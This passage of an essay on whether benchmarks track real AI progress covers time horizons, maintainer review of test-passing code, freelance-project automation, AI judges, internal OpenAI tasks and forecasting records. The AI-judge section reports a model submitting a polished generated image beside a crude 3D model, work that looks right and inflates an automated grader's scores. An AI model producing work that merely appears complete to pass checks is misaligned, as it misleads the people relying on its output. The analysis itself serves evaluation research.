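These verdicts rank the models but have no unit, so a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year can't be compared with the pace of a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

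### Code that passes the tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same piece of work can be graded both automatically and by a person. In 2026 METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept fixes that models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. For the main results, METR sent them only fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

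Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

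The evidence about the rate of improvement is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied between projects, and in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

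The share of fixes accepted can also miss progress. Claude Opus 4 had barely more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model in the study. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced fixes that worked, though they were badly written, and these are much closer to being useful.

The models got one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so today's models may do much better.

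### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether a model can complete a job that somebody paid for. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include product designs, animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need contact with the client, and projects whose success would take a long time to judge.

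Each model gets the client's brief and files. Three trained reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The reviewers agree 94.4% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the model's work passes.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The most common fault was poor quality, including childlike drawings. Many other submissions were incomplete, with cut-off videos or missing files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

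The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is too large to be luck, because with 240 projects, chance would shift the second figure by only about five points either way. Missing results can't explain it either. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. Fable 5's rate was 16.1% at that point, and would have been 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

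But the test conditions also changed. The first systems could spend up to $30 on a project, while the July limits were $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The testers also gave the newer models better software, up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism helped but doesn't say by how much, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better models.

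The table compares two models on the RLI and on the three lower tiers of FrontierMath, where a program checks the answers.

| | FrontierMath, lower tiers | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 87% | 15.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 60 | 14 |
| Success rate grew | 3.2-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Odds of success grew | 18-fold | 11-fold |

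Fable 5 scores far lower on freelance projects than on mathematics problems, but which of the two improved faster depends on the measure. Mathematics improved faster in percentage points and in odds, while the success rate on freelance work grew faster relative to its starting value. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath between the two results and the RLI's test conditions changed.

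The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Models finished some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. METR's method requires longer tasks to be harder, so it can't produce a meaningful time horizon for this kind of work.

### What happens when an AI does the grading

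Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opens both versions of a project and assesses whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers adjusted the judge until its verdicts on four older systems, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%, matched those of human reviewers. They then tested it on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
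|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated how much they had improved. It measured a gain of more than 15 percentage points from the older systems to Opus 4.8, whereas people measured a gain of 5. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. A judge can detect the crude model only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and today's models are poor at operating 3D software.

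A trend based on an AI judge could therefore show hard-to-grade work improving quickly because newer models are better at producing work that looks right. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has a milder version of this problem. Its automatic grader agrees with industry experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

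GDPval covers fields chosen by their share of the economy, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, law and software engineering. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare the best models for demanding customers, but it involves the kind of selection that critics of benchmarks complain about, so GDPval's approach is better for finding out whether progress extends across the economy.

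Partial credit can also make work look more finished than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the points. Yet none of the six models in Hong's November trial met Epoch's standard for an employee.

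AI also shows signs of improvement on this work. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. But the two trials used different tasks and scoring, so the difference between complete failure and 65% doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. These tasks were not designed as tests. For those that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

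The log-odds of success rose by about 1.05 in seven months. If METR's average slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of the time horizon applied inside OpenAI, that gain would be 1.05 ÷ 0.6 = 1.75 doublings, or roughly one every four months. METR's latest doubling time for checkable tasks is 3.6 months.

The agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of about three hours, which puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours. On METR's newest checkable tasks, the horizon is up to 27 hours. So OpenAI's data suggest that agents are far worse at real research work than at METR's tasks but have been improving at about the same rate.

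This estimate rests on two dates and an assumed slope. The tasks may also have changed, because OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate. They may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. But researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and that would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

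Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as stumbling on "core software engineering". This result fits poorly with a simple version of the artefact view, because programming is the field where developers have the most material that a program can grade. Inference code is no exception, since a program can test whether it runs and how fast. Other factors evidently matter too, perhaps including how much an agent has to know about the company's own systems.

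### Whether company data contradict the benchmarks

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI is far less capable than the well-known charts of AI progress suggest, and is improving much more slowly. Naam thinks tests that a machine can grade favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

Naam compares 80% time horizons, which Faisal reports as about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam then uses the same models' ECI scores to estimate the horizons expected from METR's chart. These are 41 times as long as the real figure for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. The ratios are above 110 for the original version of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress.

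Naam also records three objections. One serious objection is that the ECI may not be the right index for this purpose. It doesn't measure task length, so Naam has to convert its scores into task lengths and extrapolate beyond METR's measurements. For the best models on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but METR's similar figure of 27 hours is a *50%* horizon. With a typical slope, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long, or between five and six hours.

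Naam's figure for 1 September, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's horizon, which implies that OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes. Using five and a half hours instead reduces the ratio to about 27, so most of the 133-fold gap would come from the conversion rather than from any difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. This estimate is crude because the slope may differ on METR's new tasks.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for this. Such a lead might well make the charts more accurate for Anthropic's models, but it wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with estimates for the same models.

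The remaining objection is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty grading, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use a file it can't open. Such tasks affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about two hours on those tasks. If 15% of all tasks were impossible, whatever their length, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, and it does so only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall by four fifths, while its 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, to about six and a half hours. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

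An employer judging how useful the agents are today may reasonably count every failure, including those that aren't the agent's fault. But a horizon that counts impossible tasks as failures measures something different from METR's, so the ratio between them doesn't show how far the benchmark overstates the model's ability.

The comparison at 50% is less fragile. Using OpenAI's figure of 46%, the gap with METR's newest tasks is about 11- or 12-fold, which is large but much smaller than 133-fold. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and even Naam's 33-fold gap would be within that range.

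Naam's claim about the rate has less support. Faisal says the gap has roughly tripled since June, but at METR's measured pace, horizons would have grown only about 2.2-fold from June to October. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew in that time, so the gap could have tripled only if the projections rose faster than METR's trend. To that extent, the data contradict the projections, not the measurements.

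Naam may still be right that reliability is improving slowly. If OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew while success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, the agents were completing many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That pattern would appear if a fixed share of tasks were impossible or badly explained, or if the agents kept making careless mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to publish success rates for short tasks over time and say how many of the failed tasks a person could have done.

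## What trend evidence would be needed and how forecasts have fared

None of the well-known benchmarks from 2021 can still distinguish between the best models, so nobody can collect the ideal evidence for the whole period. Testers could collect better evidence from here on, but they would need different tests to show that later models are better, that the gain is general and that the pace is even.

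### What each claim would need

To show that later models are better, testers would have to give old and new models the same unseen tasks, with the same tools and budget. They could write a few thousand tasks without looking at what current models get wrong, and keep them private. Even private tasks can leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to its servers. Testers could therefore divide the tasks at random into batches of about equal difficulty, and run old and new models on a fresh batch each year.

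A claim that the gain is general needs a defined body of work, such as everything people do in the 1,016 occupations of the US labour market. Testers would draw tasks from it at random and only then work out how to grade them. This is expensive. If a model succeeds on about half of n tasks, chance can move its measured success rate up or down by roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate is about 10 percentage points. Comparing the gain on checkable tasks with the gain on other tasks involves four success rates, which doubles the margin to about 20 points. Cutting it to 5 points would take 16 times as many tasks, or 1,600 of each kind, though somewhat fewer would be enough if both models were given the same tasks. By comparison, the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects.

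To support a claim that AI is improving at an even pace, testers would have to choose a scale before seeing the results and measure progress on at least three dates. They would also have to state how much the gains can differ and still count as even, then repeat the calculation on other reasonable scales.

Recent work on Anthropic's models shows how much that last step can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many people would call progress steady at 1.1 times the old pace, but 2.9 times is nearly triple. Outsiders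 can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### A school test that keeps its old questions

American education officials have long had a similar problem. They want to know whether children read better than their parents did at the same age, but tests have to change as schools change what they teach.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal programme that tests samples of children nationwide, deals with this by running two tests. The long-term trend test uses the same sets of questions year after year to measure progress over time, while the main test follows current educational priorities to keep up with what schools teach (Campbell, 1996, *Report in Brief*). The results of the two can't be compared directly, and their trend lines don't quite match in the years that both cover.

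The trend test is still in use. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported in June 2026 that 9-year-olds read better in 2025 than in 1971, while 13-year-olds had not improved significantly.

AI testers can't simply copy this design. Children's average scores move so slowly that a test from the 1970s still works, whereas AI models can go from the bottom of a test to the top in two years. An AI test meant to last would need tasks ranging from school arithmetic to unsolved research problems, and at any given time most of them would be too easy or too hard to tell the best models apart.

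### The 1986 reading anomaly

Even NAEP had trouble measuring trends when it changed its test. The 1986 reading results showed a large drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight rise among 13-year-olds, as Beaton, Ferris and colleagues reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (1988).

NAEP officials doubted the results. They asked test publishers and state officials about other reading tests, which had not shown a similar decline, according to Education Week (1988). NAEP postponed its trend report and looked for a cause. It considered the sampling, the statistical methods, the types of questions and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing.

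A panel of experts blamed the declines on changes in how NAEP had designed and given the test. The panel thought these changes might have hurt poorer students in particular (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). But one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real.

NAEP therefore tested children again in 1988 to check whether the drop was real. The new analysis found that reading declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The most likely explanation, according to Rothman (1990) in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, is that NAEP asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Officials still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of the trend.

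Zwick, Beaton and colleagues reported the new analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They drew the lesson "When measuring change, do not change the measure" and advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after the questions had appeared in two assessments in a row.

Putting old questions in a new context can produce what looks like a national decline in reading. AI testers therefore have good reason to worry about changes in scaffolds, token limits and instructions, which are part of the measurement even when every question stays the same.

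### Giving the old and new tests together

Sometimes a test has to change anyway. NAEP says it revised its long-term trend test in 2004 partly so that children with disabilities and children still learning English could take it with extra help. That year it ran a bridge study, giving both the old and new versions so that a comparison would reveal any shift in scores caused by the new design.

Suppose children averaged 212 points on the old test some years ago. This year, one random group averages 220 on the old test and another averages 216 on the new one.

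| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| New test now, old test then | 216 − 212 = +4 |
| Old test now, old test then | 220 − 212 = +8 |
| New test now, old test now | 216 − 220 = −4 |

Without the bridge, officials would see a gain of 4 points. The second row shows that the children actually gained 8, and the third shows that the new test lowers average scores by 4 points.

An AI tester can run an old model on a new test for as long as the company keeps the model available. NAEP could not do the same with the 9-year-olds of 1984, who were 13 by 1988. Testers could run GPT-5.2 Pro on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier to find out how much of the apparent gain came from correcting the questions. Running the new model on the old test is less useful if that test is saturated.

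A bridge study gives a single correction for the average, which can mislead if the change affects some test-takers more than others. Better scaffolds, for example, tend to help weaker models most. Testers therefore need to run many models, including weak ones, on both versions.

### The checks proposed for the capabilities index

Many of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) appeared around the time progress seemed to speed up in 2024. In the comments on Lewis's essay, Lewis and a reader proposed ways to test whether the change in benchmarks caused the apparent speedup.

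| Proposed check | What it could reveal | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other curves to the benchmark scores | Whether the speed-up depends on the S-curve | Partial: there are comparisons of fit and ranking, but no published speed-up for each curve |
| Score each model only on benchmarks older than the model | Whether tests written in response to new models create the speed-up | No published result |
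| Let a benchmark's slope differ for models released before and after it | Whether tests separate the models of their own time unusually sharply | No published result |
| Use benchmarks with similar slopes across the whole range of difficulty | Whether the steeper tests since 2024 create the speed-up | No published result |
| Simulate benchmarks whose curves have slightly different shapes | How large a false speed-up such differences can produce | Partial: Epoch's simulations varied the noise and the length of the record |

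Epoch AI's researchers dropped benchmarks at random. This can't reveal a fault shared by most of the newer benchmarks, because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of old and new.

The easiest check is to try another single curve for all the benchmarks, but Lewis is more worried that different benchmarks need different curves. Lewis compares the index to a distance measured with several rulers laid end to end. Uneven marks on the rulers matter little over long distances, but the total is wrong if the rulers differ in length. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way.

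Scoring models only on benchmarks older than they are reduces one bias but may increase another, because the questions may be in the models' training data. Older benchmarks are also more likely to be saturated, and with fewer useful scores the index would become less certain. If the speed-up then disappeared, it might be because there was too little data to detect it.

Balancing the slopes has a similar drawback, though it seems the most direct test of Lewis's worry about steeper benchmarks. Lewis also suggested having people rate how much each benchmark depends on reasoning, then giving the different kinds equal weight throughout. But if reasoning matters more to the value of the most advanced models, giving it more weight at the top of the index might be right.

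All of these checks use existing scores or simulated ones, so researchers could do them without running a single new test.

### Timing people who use an old or a new model

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. The obvious experiment compares people working with and without AI, but that has become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that its study of software developers was probably missing the most active users of AI, because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to work without it. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50. If the people who benefit most don't take part, the measured benefit is likely to be too low, and the error will probably grow as models improve.

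In the METR research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model a little further).

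Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The two models were released about four months apart.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better programmers all got the newer model, though one group could still be stronger by chance. The main limitation is that the study used only one task, an optimisation task that a program can grade by timing the result. The study is a pilot of a method, and METR labels the note unpolished.

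A speed-up of 1.8 times also doesn't mean that Fable 5 is 1.8 times as good. Suppose people using an older model cut a program's running time by 48% after four hours and by 50% after eight, because the easy improvements come first. With a newer model that was only two percentage points better at every stage, they would reach 50% after four hours. That would count as a twofold speed-up, although the finished programs would be almost the same.

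Still, hours of work are a unit employers can understand, and researchers could repeat the same trial on each new generation of models with new participants. If every model released four months after the last one cut the time by a similar factor, that would be good evidence of an even pace by that measure, for that task. Trials across many tasks could provide some evidence about a whole field.

This need not cost much by the standards of AI companies. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes timing engineers on about 50 tasks with every new model. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 a model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in valuable fields. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials with AI. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks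 and better records of which AI versions the researchers used.

### Why forecasts made in advance count for more

Anyone who fits a trend to past scores already knows those scores, so they can try several starting dates, sets of benchmarks and curves, and keep the combination that looks best, perhaps without noticing. Moss's four growth curves all fitted METR's past time horizons about equally well but made very different predictions.

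A forecast made in advance removes most of this freedom, as long as the forecaster names the test, the date and the rules. The forecast also has to be narrow enough to fail. Somebody who predicts a score between 10% and 90% will usually be right, so we learn very little from the result.

But scores on a skewed test can also be forecast correctly, so accurate forecasts are better evidence that a trend is real than that it measures the right thing. If developers train every year on the kind of problem a benchmark tests most, a forecaster who knows this can predict its scores very well without knowing anything about the work it leaves out.

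### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. They gave probabilities for a range of scores and were paid according to their accuracy.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results. The best score on MATH, a test of competition problems, was 6.9% in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and did not expect models to pass 50% until 2025, but the June 2022 result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their forecasts.

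Models also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos. They did worse than expected only on a test of reliability under attack, in which someone alters small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset to fool the model.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which probably made some forecasts too narrow. This can't explain the whole miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group put the chance of a score above 50.3% by *2026* at only about one in four.

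However, Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too *high*. Google had also trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of math-related material. The forecasters badly underestimated how soon somebody would make a model good at these problems, but one such result is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress in general.

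Forecasts for the next year were better. In June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), that was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, meaning Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU.

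Steinhardt had published reasons as well as numbers, so readers could check whether the forecast was right for the right reasons. Most of the predicted causes of improvement appeared, such as larger models and better step-by-step working, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. Because a number alone can be right by luck, a forecast with reasons is a much better test of how well the forecaster understands progress.

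The contest also shows why the rules need to stay the same. It did not allow calculators. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, nearly 15 points above the official record. Changing the rules later to allow that result would have changed the apparent pace of progress even though the questions were the same.

### A forecast that ran too high

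Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the 421 participants with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
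| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The forecasters expected scores on it to rise about 16 points above o3's, but they rose 9.

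Some forecasters had expected AI companies to work hard to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. Others expected scores to rise quickly to around 90%, where benchmarks tend to saturate. Epoch AI was puzzled that this didn't happen. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of questions were faulty, and the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems.

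OpenAI's audit implied that a model could legitimately score no more than about 84%, which makes faulty questions a more likely explanation. The models together exceeded that limit, possibly because they had memorised repairs. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged the test more than the models.

Several forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might make their models look dangerous. Forecasting benchmark scores partly means predicting what companies will choose to train for and publish.

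The same people underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected it to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If benchmarks only exaggerated progress, one might expect forecasters who trusted them to overestimate revenue, though revenue depends on much besides AI's abilities.

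### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted METR's best measured time horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, and Cotra chose a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Cotra gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40 hours.

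By early March that seemed much too low. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Cotra now guessed that the horizon, if anyone could still measure it, would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

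In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of the figure in the March revision. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 27 to 100 hours would take almost seven months, so the revision looks too high unless a new model makes an exceptional jump in the last weeks of the year.

The comparison is loose because METR's November tasks were new and harder, while Cotra was predicting results on tasks like the old ones. A model might well have a longer horizon on the older kind of task. But the March revision also relied on METR's very noisy estimate for Opus 4.6.

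The January forecast did better, but it doesn't show that the pace was steady. If the horizon grew from five hours to 15 in a year, it would double about every seven and a half months. If it grew to 40 hours, it would double every four months. Both outcomes were inside Cotra's 60% range, so the forecast could have come true whether the old trend continued or growth became nearly twice as fast.
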